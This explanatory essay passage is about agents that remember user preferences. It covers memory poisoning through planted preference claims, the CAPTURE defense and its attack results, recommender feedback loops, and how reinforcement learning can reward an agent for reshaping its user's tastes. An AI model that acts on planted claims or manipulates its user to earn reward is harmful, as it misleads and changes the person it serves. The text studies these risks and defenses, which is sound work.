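Suppose the log does have that field, and it shows that Ruth bought the ribs herself. The purchase reflected her own preference at the time and nobody forged the entry, so a filter for planted text would correctly let it through. The agent would make its mistake later, if it concluded that she likes meat from one purchase made under a countdown.

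The agent can avoid that mistake by giving the purchase less weight. In the *SusBench* experiment, people kept 56 percent of the preselected options that their task hadn't called for. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ruth wants delivery insurance, and that anyone who wants it will keep it. If the site preselected it and she left it in the basket, the chance rises only to 31 percent:

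0.20 × 1 / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.56) = 0.31

If Ruth had to add the insurance herself, and only 5 percent of people who don't want it would add it by mistake, the same calculation gives an 83 percent chance that she wants it. A log that records only the time, type, object and website of each action would show both purchases as identical.

To tell the user's own preferences from choices the site prompted, an agent would have to record, for each choice, whether the site preselected the option, showed a countdown, offered a discount or labelled the item as sponsored. A browser agent is well placed to do this because it sees the page. The studies above show that it will miss some of these designs, and none of those studies tested whether such a record leads to a more accurate profile. Better records also can't settle whether a want that an advertiser prompted should count at all.

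### How CAPTURE decides what to believe

When an agent reads a new claim about its user, it has to decide how to treat it, because the claim may be a planted fact or a borrowed preference. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system for making this decision. In its example, an agent's user likes detailed technical explanations, but in the sixth week the agent reads that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in short daily meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. Someone else may also have planted the sentence in a document.

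CAPTURE handles each new message, document or tool result in four steps:

1. A small language model extracts any claim about the user's preferences, with its scope, its source, how long it is likely to hold and how confident the model is. About seven in ten events contain no such claim, and the model has learned to pass over them.
2. A second trained component, called the gate, compares the claim with what the system believes about the user. It also takes account of the time since the last event, so nine days of silence count differently from nine minutes.
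3. The gate chooses one of six actions.
4. When the agent later answers a request, it retrieves relevant notes, writes several candidate answers and picks the most useful one that passes a safety check. Nothing in memory can loosen that check.

| Action | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Retain | Keep "vegetarian" and ignore a sarcastic remark |
| Add | Write a new note that she likes oat milk |
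| Narrow | Limit "vegetarian" to her own meals |
| Revise | Replace "vegetarian" with "eats meat" |
| Quarantine | Hold "likes meat" without using it |
| Ask | "Do you eat meat again?" |

The gate gives each action a probability and prompts the user when the probabilities are too evenly spread. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen at most once in twelve interactions.

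Notes go into one of three layers, according to how long the preference is likely to last. Confidence in a note falls exponentially from the last time evidence supported it:

confidence after t days = starting confidence × σ × e^(−γt)

Here γ (gamma) is the layer's daily decay rate, and σ (sigma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate sets from its current representation of the user. The table shows the effect of γ alone.

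| Kind of note | Decay rate per day | Time to fall by half | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient, such as a goal for one session | 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.1% |
| Contextual, tied to a project or setting | 0.1 | 7 days | 25% |
| Stable, such as a lasting value | 0.01 | 69 days | 87% |
| In quarantine, whatever its layer | 0.135 | 5 days | 15% |

One sentence can't overwrite a stable note. The system requires two confident statements from the user in different sessions, or three in one session.

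Quarantine holds claims that may be true but lack support, and the agent can't retrieve them or use them in an answer. If good evidence supports a claim within about 14 days, the system moves it to the appropriate layer. Otherwise, the system removes it. In tests, 58 percent of the planted claims that CAPTURE blocked ended this way.

Quarantine would have kept the agent from acting on the reader's comment and adding meat to Ruth's baskets, so it could not have mistaken her approval of the baskets for confirmation of the note.

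Like any fixed forgetting rate, these rates handle allergies and yearly visits poorly. After a year without new evidence, even a stable note keeps only about 3 percent of its starting confidence.

### What recency and source can't tell an agent

A simpler system might look only at recency and source. Recency is the time since evidence last supported the belief that the new claim contradicts, and source is the channel the claim came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such rule can do. Let F be the share of planted claims the rule accepts and R the share of real changes it rejects. Against the attacker who best imitates real changes:

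F + R ≥ 1 − δ

δ (delta) measures how different real changes and planted claims look when the agent can see only recency and source. To find it, take any group of cases defined by those two features, such as "from a document, more than a week after the last evidence". Compare the share of real changes that fall in the group with the share of planted claims that do. δ is the largest difference that any group gives, once the attacker has made it as small as possible. If δ is 0, the two look the same, and if δ is 1, they never overlap.

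In the proof, a rule accepts the claims in some group and rejects the rest. If the group contains a share G of the real changes and a share F of the planted claims, the rule rejects a share R = 1 − G of the real changes. Therefore F + R = 1 − (G − F), and G − F can't be greater than δ.

Suppose δ is 0.3, so that the two error rates add up to at least 70 percent.

| Real changes rejected | Planted claims accepted, at least |
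|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 10% |

A stricter rule would accept fewer planted claims but miss more of Ruth's real changes. An agent that followed nine in ten of her real changes would also accept at least six in ten planted claims.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on 480 pairs, each matching a real change with a planted claim on the same topic at the same point in a conversation. For their own set of attacks, the difference was about 0.34, so the two error rates of any rule that uses only recency and source must total at least 66.5 percent. A filter that trusted only the user's channel accepted 20.8 percent of the planted claims and rejected 45.6 percent of the real changes, so it did as well as such a rule can. A separate classifier that read the whole history was right 83.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a total error of 33 percent. The earlier conversation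 therefore contains considerable evidence beyond recency and source, such as whether the user has made similar changes before.

### When asking is worth the cost

Asking the user also gets around the limit, because it gives the agent new information. Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, ε (epsilon) the chance that the user's answer is wrong, and κ (kappa) the cost of the question as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The agent should ask when:

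κ + ε < e

Suppose real changes and planted claims are equally common and δ is 0.3. A rule using only recency and source will then be wrong at least (1 − 0.3)/2, or 35 percent, of the time. If a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake and 8 percent of answers are wrong, the left side is 10 + 8 = 18 percent. That is below 35 percent, so asking every time is better than never asking. Asking selectively is better still, because when the agent is 95 percent sure about a claim, e is only 5 percent and it should act without asking.

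Hossain and colleagues used their own data to estimate the cost of a question at 0.094 and the error rate of answers at 0.08, which add up to about 0.17. They caution that they measured the cost on a different scale from the one in the proof, so the comparison is only illustrative.

Whether an agent should routinely ask the user about contradictory claims depends heavily on the share that are planted. If only one in twenty is planted, an agent that accepts them all is wrong 5 percent of the time, and routine questions would cause more trouble than they prevent unless planted claims do unusual harm.

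The proof also assumes that the attacker can't influence the user's answer. That is reasonable for a planted fact, since Ruth knows whether she has said she likes meat. But if an advertisement made her want the ribs, she would truthfully say she wanted them.

### Results and where the gain came from

To test CAPTURE, Hossain and colleagues built D-PREFGUARD, a benchmark of 2,400 simulated conversation histories from 480 invented users. It has five parts: stable preferences, real changes in preference, harmless noise such as sarcasm and typing errors, planted claims, and preferences that conflict with safety. The real changes can be abrupt, gradual, recurring or tied to a context. The researchers set aside 480 of the histories for the final test.

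CAPTURE was compared with four other systems. One retrieves the most recent evidence, and another, StateMem, replaces an old note whenever a new claim contradicts it. A third, the provenance filter, accepts claims only from the user's channel. The last is a Transformer, a common type of neural network, trained on the same labelled examples as CAPTURE.

| System | Planted claims that affected an answer | Real changes followed | Noise saved as a preference | Answers preferred to those without personalisation |
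|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent evidence | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 66.1% |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 61.5% |
| Transformer with the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 69.3% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 71.5% |

CAPTURE did better than the provenance filter on all four measures, though the filter was slightly better at stopping claims from outside documents, letting through 4.8 percent compared with 7.0 percent for CAPTURE. When someone else's text carried the user's label, the filter let through 43.6 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for CAPTURE.

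Much of the improvement came from training on labelled examples. The Transformer had no separate layers and treated time more simply, but relative to StateMem it achieved 81 percent of CAPTURE's reduction in poisoning and 59 percent of its gain in preferred answers. Unlike StateMem, it could also quarantine claims and ask questions, so the labels alone may account for somewhat less of the improvement. Letting StateMem ask questions lowered its poisoning rate from 34.8 to 30.5 percent.

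CAPTURE's layers still helped it follow real changes; without them, the share it followed fell by 5.4 percentage points. Removing the gate raised poisoning by 22 points, and hiding the source of each claim raised it by 14, so the system depends on provenance, although provenance alone isn't sufficient.

### Stronger attacks and real histories

CAPTURE lost its security advantage over the provenance filter when the attacker could study a copy of the system. Its poisoning rate rose from 11.5 to 24.7 percent, while the filter's rose from 20.0 to 22.1 percent. The difference between the two higher rates is within the margin of error. Twelve outside testers who had not seen the benchmark's attacks wrote 240 of their own, which succeeded 18.3 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3 percent against the filter.

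A builder who expects skilled attackers therefore can't choose CAPTURE for its security alone. Its advantage over the filter is that it followed more real changes, 83.5 percent compared with 74.1 percent, but it adds about 2.5 seconds to each turn, while the filter adds half a second. Both let through more than a fifth of the strongest attacks, so irreversible actions still need confirmation outside the profile.

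Language models wrote the benchmark's conversations, and the same program produced the training labels and set up the test cases. However, the test cases used different users, topics and attacks from the training data, and a different model wrote their text. Three annotators checked only 300 of the 2,400 histories. CAPTURE reads only text, so the results don't show how it would treat the clicks and screenshots that make up much of a browser agent's evidence.

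HorizonBench, another group's benchmark, follows simulated users for about six months and contains no attacks. On it, CAPTURE scored 0.78 for updating beliefs correctly, and the system that used the most recent evidence scored 0.79. The provenance filter scored only 0.57, because treating everything outside the user's channel as untrusted makes belief updates much less accurate when there are no attacks.

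The evidence from real people comes from replaying their saved histories. Forty participants used an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labelled each preference the software extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then planted six claims in each history and ran each system on the altered histories.

| System | Planted claims that affected an answer (95% interval) | Answers preferred to those without personalisation |
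|---|---|---|
| StateMem | 28% (20–36) | 63.0% |
| Provenance filter | 15% (9–22) | 58.5% |
| CAPTURE | 12% (7–18) | 67.5% |

With only 40 people, the small difference in poisoning between CAPTURE and the filter could be due to chance. The replay also favored CAPTURE by answering its questions with the participant's stored labels, so no one could misread a question or click "yes" to get rid of it.

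All the participants had used the same assistant, which had no memory of them. Hossain and colleagues chose it so that none of the systems being tested could influence the histories used to judge them. An agent in daily use cannot learn from a neutral history like this, because its earlier choices have already affected what its user sees, clicks and buys.

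## Keeping the agent's own choices out of the evidence

This problem first appeared in recommender systems, which choose the products, films or news stories a person sees. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of a film recommender that regularly retrains on its viewers' ratings.

One viewer likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend dramas to both. Both rate them highly, so it recommends more dramas, receives more high ratings and infers that the two viewers have the same taste. Every rating is sincere, but the system never offered the horror and science fiction films that would have shown how their tastes differ.

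### A wrong profile or a changed user

The two viewers' tastes stay the same throughout, and only the system's estimate of them goes wrong, which is called profile drift. A loop can also change the person's tastes, which is called preference drift. If Ruth's agent orders the same coffee every week, she may grow used to it and come to prefer it to another brand she used to like just as much. An agent can repair a distorted profile by analysing its records better, but this would not restore Ruth's old taste.

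The records alone rarely show which of the two has happened. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate them with a simple equation:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender

Only the left side is known, and according to the paper, the equation has no solution without strong assumptions. The paper's method assumes, among other things, that the recommender's effect is limited, and it uses a table of ratings from many users. It gives each collection of ratings a score for the recommender's influence, which ranged from 0.04 for one set of joke ratings to 0.38 for one set of film ratings. The paper's "true" ratings still include the effects of advertisements and friends, so even a perfect solution would treat Ruth's response to the meat producer's column as her own taste.

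Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled the "filter bubble", a narrowing of what the system shows, separately from the "echo chamber", a change in the user's interest caused by repeated exposure. They call interest "degenerate" if it can move without limit from where it started. In their simulation, a user saw 5 of 100 items at a time, and each click or refusal slightly changed the user's interest in that item. Four of the five recommenders they tried soon narrowed to five items, which were also the ones the user now liked most. The fifth, which chose items at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly.

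In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) used a more realistic recommender, which applies what it learns about one item to similar items. They assumed that users like items they are inclined towards slightly more than the system predicts, and items they are disinclined towards slightly less. They proved that user and system then never reach a stable state unless the user has no preferences at all. From any other starting point, the system's estimate of the user's preferences grows stronger with every update.

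Both models show what would happen if people changed in the assumed way, not that they do. Kalimeris and colleagues also report a large experiment at Facebook, in which reducing the amount of potentially objectionable video people saw raised engagement by up to 2 percent. That result helps in judging whether intervening reduces engagement, but engagement doesn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed.

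### Evidence from shoppers and viewers

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that simulated customers who followed more recommendations bought a wider range of products, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations trapped people in filter bubbles. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years of shopping. For each purchase, a customer had a fixed probability of following a recommendation and otherwise chose by a formula based on popularity, past purchases and chance. The recommender retrained every month.

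The more often customers followed recommendations, the more evenly each customer spread their purchases. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when a customer buys every item on their list equally often, fell by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender. But diversity across all customers fell by up to 28 percent for most recommenders. With one recommender, LightGCN, the overlap between customers' purchases rose by 110 percent.

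LightGCN also shows how both results can be true. When customers always followed its recommendations, it suggested only the 20 most popular kinds of product. Customers who buy evenly from those 20 kinds each have a varied basket, but their baskets are all the same.

A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the apparent benefit to individuals. The researchers simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm with eight recommenders. At the end of the two years, people who followed recommendations more often again tended to have more varied consumption, especially in music. But when the researchers held the rate of following recommendations fixed, each person's consumption became steadily less varied from month to month, whatever the rate.

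The tested rates of following recommendations included zero, so the recommender can't be the only cause of the narrowing. The formula for people's own choices takes two fifths of its options from what they have consumed most, which may have a similar effect. The results for collective demand also depend on the market. On Amazon, one recommender raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 as the rate went from zero to 100 percent, while the changes in music were mild.

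In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) found a different result when they analysed a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, run in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment.

| Measure | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
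| Concentration of recommendations on few titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of viewing on few titles | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Viewing moved from the most popular 5 percent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. A better recommender therefore spread demand out, whereas in the simulations heavier use of a recommender often concentrated it. The two findings may be compatible, because the most accurate recommender in the 2025 simulation left collective diversity roughly unchanged.

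Netflix employed all the researchers during the project. Their experiment also compares two versions of a recommender, so it can't show what subscribers would have watched without a recommender or whether anyone's taste changed.

A second field experiment shows how much a system may learn from a single recommendation of its own. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some sleep. It stopped doing this for each user once one such clip had appeared in their feed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users in this group with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and overall use by 2.18 percent, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

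Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed a liking for celebrity videos that the system had underestimated, and that the system then recommended more of them. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign very probably caused the increase in use. The size of the effect is surprising, though, because only 18 percent of the first group received a clip, compared with 2 percent of the second. We also can't tell from the increase whether the loop corrected the profiles of people who had always liked celebrity videos or gave them a new taste that week.

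### How people resist recommendations

Automated tests can exaggerate a recommender's power over people. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that test accounts which follow every recommendation end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by routes other than recommendations, such as other websites. People are also selective about what they watch. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. A browser agent that accepted a site's suggestions on its user's behalf would behave more like the test accounts.

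Some people may also turn down recommendations to protect their own views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a person's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After a click, it changes as follows:

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

α is the weight of the person's original opinion, and β is the weight of their current one. If the person doesn't click, the recommendation has no weight, and α and β increase in proportion.

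Suppose Ruth starts at −1, firmly against eating meat, and the agent keeps recommending articles at +1. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and she reads all of them, her opinion ends up at +0.25, slightly in favour. If she then stops reading them, each step takes her 60 percent of the way back to −1, and after three steps she is at −0.92. She can also keep the drift within a limit she chooses by reading only some of the articles and cutting down whenever her opinion passes that limit, but she then misses articles she would have enjoyed.

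*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) extended the model to people who influence one another. Clicking less still limits drift, but not as much, because the recommendations also reach a person through friends who keep clicking. Both versions of the model assume that people remember their original opinion and notice how far they have moved from it. They also assume that people do their own clicking, but a browser agent may click for its user.

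### When the agent does the buying

Netflix could measure the effect of its improvements because it withheld them from some subscribers. Ruth's agent has only one user, so it has no control group. It also can't use Sinha and colleagues' method, which needs ratings from many people.

An agent that learns from one user has far less data than a recommender that learns from many. In the 2025 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations barely changed the variety of purchases among the tenth of customers who bought least, probably because the recommenders had learned too little about them. The same may not hold for someone whose agent buys coffee once a week, because an agent with permission to shop can make the offer and complete the purchase itself, while a recommender has to persuade its user.

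Suppose Ruth has bought coffee five times, choosing brand A three times and brand B twice. She then has her agent buy the coffee. It always buys the brand that appears most often in its record and adds each purchase to that record.

| Purchases made by the agent | Brand A in the whole record | Brand A among Ruth's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 60% |
| 5 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 60% |
| 15 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60% |
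| 95 | 98 of 100 (98%) | 60% |

The agent also becomes more confident. If it starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, Ruth's five choices give a 66 percent chance that she picks A more often than B. The 100 entries make that almost certain, although 95 of them contain no information about her.

The record then becomes very hard to change. If Ruth stopped liking brand A and began buying B herself, she would have to buy it 97 times before B overtook A. If the agent counted only her own choices, two purchases would be enough.

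Buying both brands in proportion to their shares wouldn't solve the problem. The share of A would rise or fall with the agent's first few random purchases and then settle. In about 36 percent of cases it would settle below 40 percent or above 80 percent, even though Ruth had made no new choices.

If the log records whether Ruth or the agent made each choice, as it must to catch deceptive designs, the agent can leave its own choices out of the count. The label takes almost no storage, but assigning it requires some judgement. When Ruth approves a basket of forty items, her approval is only weak evidence that she prefers the coffee in it, as Zheng and colleagues' experiment with faulty plans suggests. When she replaces A with B, the choice is hers and should count in full. When she tells the agent to "get the usual", it decides what "the usual" means, so the brand it buys is still the agent's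 choice.

Labelling also shows how little evidence the agent has. At one purchase a week, the 95 purchases would take almost two years, and the evidence about Ruth's taste in coffee would still be five old choices.

### Counting offers as well as choices

Labeling who made each choice doesn't help when Ruth makes every choice herself from what the agent offers. Suppose the agent offers her one coffee at a time, brand A 90 times and brand B 10 times, and she accepts half the offers of each.

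| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Times offered | 90 | 10 |
| Times accepted | 45 | 5 |
| Share of all acceptances | 90% | 10% |
| Accepted per offer | 50% | 50% |

Dividing each count by the number of offers shows that Ruth likes A and B equally, even though she accepted A 45 times and B only 5 times. Engineers often do the same calculation by giving each acceptance a weight of 1 divided by the chance of that offer. An acceptance of A then counts 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and an acceptance of B counts 1/0.1, or 10, so each total is 50.

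Krauth and colleagues apply a related correction to a whole recommender. Their method, CAFL, weights each response in training using the probability that the system would recommend that item, given everything it had recorded up to then. In simulations, CAFL made recommendations more accurate than earlier corrections did.

To use such weights, an agent has to log its offers, including those Ruth ignored. The table shows what the log could contain for four events.

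| Event | Who chose | What Ruth saw | Chance of that offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A in the weekly order | Agent | One line in a basket of forty | Not needed, since the purchase doesn't count |
| Brand A accepted | Ruth | Brand A alone | 90% |
| Brand B declined | Ruth | Brand B alone | 10% |
| Brand B found by searching | Ruth | The supermarket's results page | Unknown |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. A conventional recommender calculates such probabilities anyway, but an agent built on a language model may name a product without calculating them. Its builder would need ordinary software to draw each offer at random with known probabilities. The agent doesn't control the supermarket's own ranking, so it can record the order of the results but not how the shop produced it. A full log of everything Ruth saw and ignored is also more sensitive than a list of what she bought.

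Weighting makes the estimate for a rarely offered brand very uncertain. Ruth accepted A in 45 of 90 offers, so her true acceptance rate for A probably lies between 40 and 60 percent. She accepted B in 5 of 10 offers, which gives a range of 24 to 76 percent. One more acceptance would raise B's rate by 10 percentage points but A's by only about 1. If the agent never offers B, it can't estimate B's rate at all, because it would have to divide by zero.

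The comparison can also mislead if the agent chose when to offer each brand. Suppose it offered B only when A was sold out, and Ruth was annoyed about that. Her low acceptance of B would then reflect the circumstances of the offer. And if the agent shows both brands together, it has to account for their order, since people click more on whatever comes first.

Dividing by exposure corrects the profile, but it can't remove a change in Ruth's own taste. Suppose that seeing A 90 times made her like it more, and she accepted it 54 times. Her acceptance rates would be 60 percent for A and 50 percent for B. Those rates would match her current taste, but they wouldn't show that the agent had helped to form it.

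### What random offers cost

An agent can get better evidence by choosing some offers at random, because its beliefs about Ruth then have no influence on what she sees. Krauth and colleagues note that a recommender that always chose at random would have no feedback loop, but its recommendations would be too poor to use. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that entirely random recommendations on Netflix would reduce engagement by 16 percent and barely increase the variety of what people watch. If the loss were proportional, randomising one offer in twenty would reduce engagement by less than 1 percent.

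With a single user, the bigger problem is how long random offers take to produce enough evidence. Suppose Ruth would accept brand A 80 percent of the time and brand B 50 percent. The agent would need about 40 random offers of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At one offer a week, those 80 offers would take a year and a half. If the rates were 60 and 50 percent, it would need about 390 offers of each, which would take 15 years. Netflix could detect a change of a fifth of a percent in 60 days because it had millions of subscribers.

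Random offers are therefore practical only for things Ruth buys often and for detecting large differences in preference. They should also be harmless. The agent could randomise which of two similar coffees it suggests, but it shouldn't offer meat to a vegetarian or test whether an allergy still holds.

Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that random offers can also speed up drift. Such offers usually slowed the drift in the simulated user's interests. But adding a little randomness to a recommender that already knew those interests perfectly made the drift faster, because the recommender came across items whose appeal grew more quickly with exposure. Larger amounts of randomness slowed it again. Even one unusual offer may have lasting effects, as with the celebrity clips, so the agent should log its random offers like any others.

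### Leaving some choices to the user

Ruth could also make some of the choices without the agent. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial in which people controlled how a system recommended content to them. They changed their settings 248 times and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend something. When the system gave more weight to diversity, they clicked on 3.3 percentage points fewer of its recommendations, but they valued being able to choose that mode. A builder could likewise let Ruth ask for variety when she wants it.

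The agent might let Ruth choose the coffee every eighth week. It would open the supermarket's coffee page, highlight nothing, and record what she picked. That would take her a minute or two each time and give the agent six or seven new choices a year, more than she made before she handed over the job. The agent could do this only for purchases where its evidence is old or sparse, and keep buying salt and dishwasher tablets without her.

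The agent would still have influenced her choices. After two years of brand A every morning, Ruth may pick A because it tastes right to her now, and the agent would be correct to record that she prefers it. Neither she nor the agent could determine whether she would have preferred it anyway. If training had rewarded the agent for every purchase she accepted, it would also have rewarded the agent for making her fond of brand A.

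## Why training can reward an agent for changing its user

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. Suppose a developer trains Ruth's agent this way and gives it one point whenever she accepts a coffee it suggests. If the agent varies its suggestions to match her mood, she accepts 60 percent of them. If it offers brand A every week, she accepts only 40 percent for the first four weeks, then gets used to the taste and accepts 90 percent.

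| Weeks of training | Average points for varied suggestions | Average points for brand A every week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 52 | 31.2 | 44.8 |

From the seventh week, the agent gets more points by forming a habit in Ruth than by following her taste. Points count the same whether the agent gets them by changing her taste or by learning it, so training strengthens whichever behaviour brings in more. The agent doesn't need a plan to manipulate Ruth, or even a concept of manipulation, for this to happen.

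### A model of a user who can change

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to users whose judgements change, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

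M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

| Part | Meaning | Ruth's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What the shop has in stock |
| Θ (theta) | The possible states of the user's mind | How much she likes each brand |
| A | The agent's possible actions | Suggest A, suggest B, do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state of the world and the user, given the current ones and the action | How likely she is to get used to A |
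| R_θ | The reward for a step, as a user in state θ would judge it | Her rating of this week's coffee |

If Ruth changes by March, the same coffee can earn a different reward from her then than it does now. θ also includes beliefs and moods, because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback can't reliably separate these from preferences. θ can therefore change without any preference drift.

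Someone still has to decide which version of the user does the judging. A common choice is to score each step by the user's state at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks in effect use this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. Some current methods for training assistants do the same. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, an assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the turns of a conversation with a simulated user.

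### Influence compared with inaction

To say that an agent changed someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how the user's state would have developed if the agent had done nothing. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is the policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the user if:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

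A policy influences the user if it makes their likely path through different states of mind differ from the one they would have taken had the agent done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user. If even one of those policies does not, the objective creates no such incentive, although training could still arrive at one that does.

This definition covers accidental side effects as well as influence that raises the reward, and it includes welcome influence, such as a language tutor's. For a browser agent, the baseline is hard to define. If Ruth's agent did nothing, she would do her own shopping on a site full of advertisements, or perhaps use another company's agent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and admit that what they count as inaction in one of their examples is somewhat arbitrary.

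### When influence starts to pay

In another of their examples, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self whenever the system does nothing. Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 as his old self and +100 as a conspiracy theorist.

If the system shows him theories at every step, the first step scores −100 and each of the H − 1 later steps scores +100:

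−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The table compares this total with two possible scores for inaction. The second score comes from a story with the same structure, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise.

| Steps | Influence at every step | Inaction, at 0 a step | Inaction, at 10 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
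| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

With either score for inaction, influencing Bob scores higher from the third step on. A table in the paper's appendix lists influencing him as optimal at every horizon, but that can't be right for a single step, where it would lose 100 points and gain nothing.

Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has exercised. Many people would welcome her change and object to Bob's, though the rewards for influence are the same in both cases. The calculation can show that there is an incentive to influence the user, but not whether the influence is good for them.

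Real-time reward can even favour a change that the user opposes both before and after it happens. In a third example, the original user gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and the changed user gives 25 and 20 respectively. Both would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the user alone scores 50. Influencing the user at every step except the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the changed user gives higher scores for everything. An agent that learned from star ratings would have the same incentive if flattery made its user rate more generously.

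### The theorem on long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that influence will eventually pay in a whole class of cases. The user has two possible states, "before" and "after", and can't return to the first. The process has a finite number of states, and each action has one certain outcome. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The condition is:

r̄(π, s′, after) − max r̄(π*, s₀, before) > ε

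The first term is the average reward that some policy π earns after the user has changed, starting from the resulting state s′. The second is the highest average reward that any policy π* can earn from the starting state s₀ without ever changing the user. If the first term exceeds the second by more than some ε > 0, real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

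The proof depends on the loss from influencing the user being fixed while the gain keeps growing. Influencing the user takes a limited number of steps and may lose some reward, say C points in total. After that, the influencing policy earns at least about ε more per step than any policy that doesn't influence the user, so its total reward is higher once the horizon is longer than roughly C/ε.

We can apply the same reasoning to Ruth if we treat her average acceptance rates as fixed rewards and her new habit as permanent. The agent loses 0.8 points over the four weeks of unpopular coffee and gains 0.3 in each later week, so it recovers the loss within three more weeks.

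The theorem doesn't cover Bob, whose preferences return to what they were when the system stops, but the direct calculation shows that the incentive exists in his case. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it doesn't apply when changing the user doesn't raise the average reward. For example, if Ruth accepted 60 percent of suggestions whatever the agent did, the agent would gain nothing by changing her taste.

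### Why short horizons don't solve it

A developer might respond by training the agent to consider only the current step. That would remove the incentive to influence Bob, because the first step loses the agent 100 points. But the agent would also ignore later losses from influence that earns points immediately.

The paper's example is clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks than ordinary news, but readers then trust the recommendations less. Suppose a trusting reader gives ordinary news 10 points and clickbait 15, while a disappointed reader gives ordinary news only 2. Over one step, clickbait scores higher. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news scores 17, and news both times scores 20. With a longer horizon, the agent therefore has a reason to protect the reader's trust until the last step, when there are no future clicks to lose.

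According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and succeeded. However, a longer horizon could also allow a recommender to discover ways of making people compulsive viewers, which take too many steps to pay off in short training. Lengthening the horizon has three separate effects:

| What changes | Effect on influence |
|---|---|
| Training includes plans with more steps | More kinds of influence become possible |
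| The agent has more time to recover an early loss | Influence like that on Bob becomes worthwhile |
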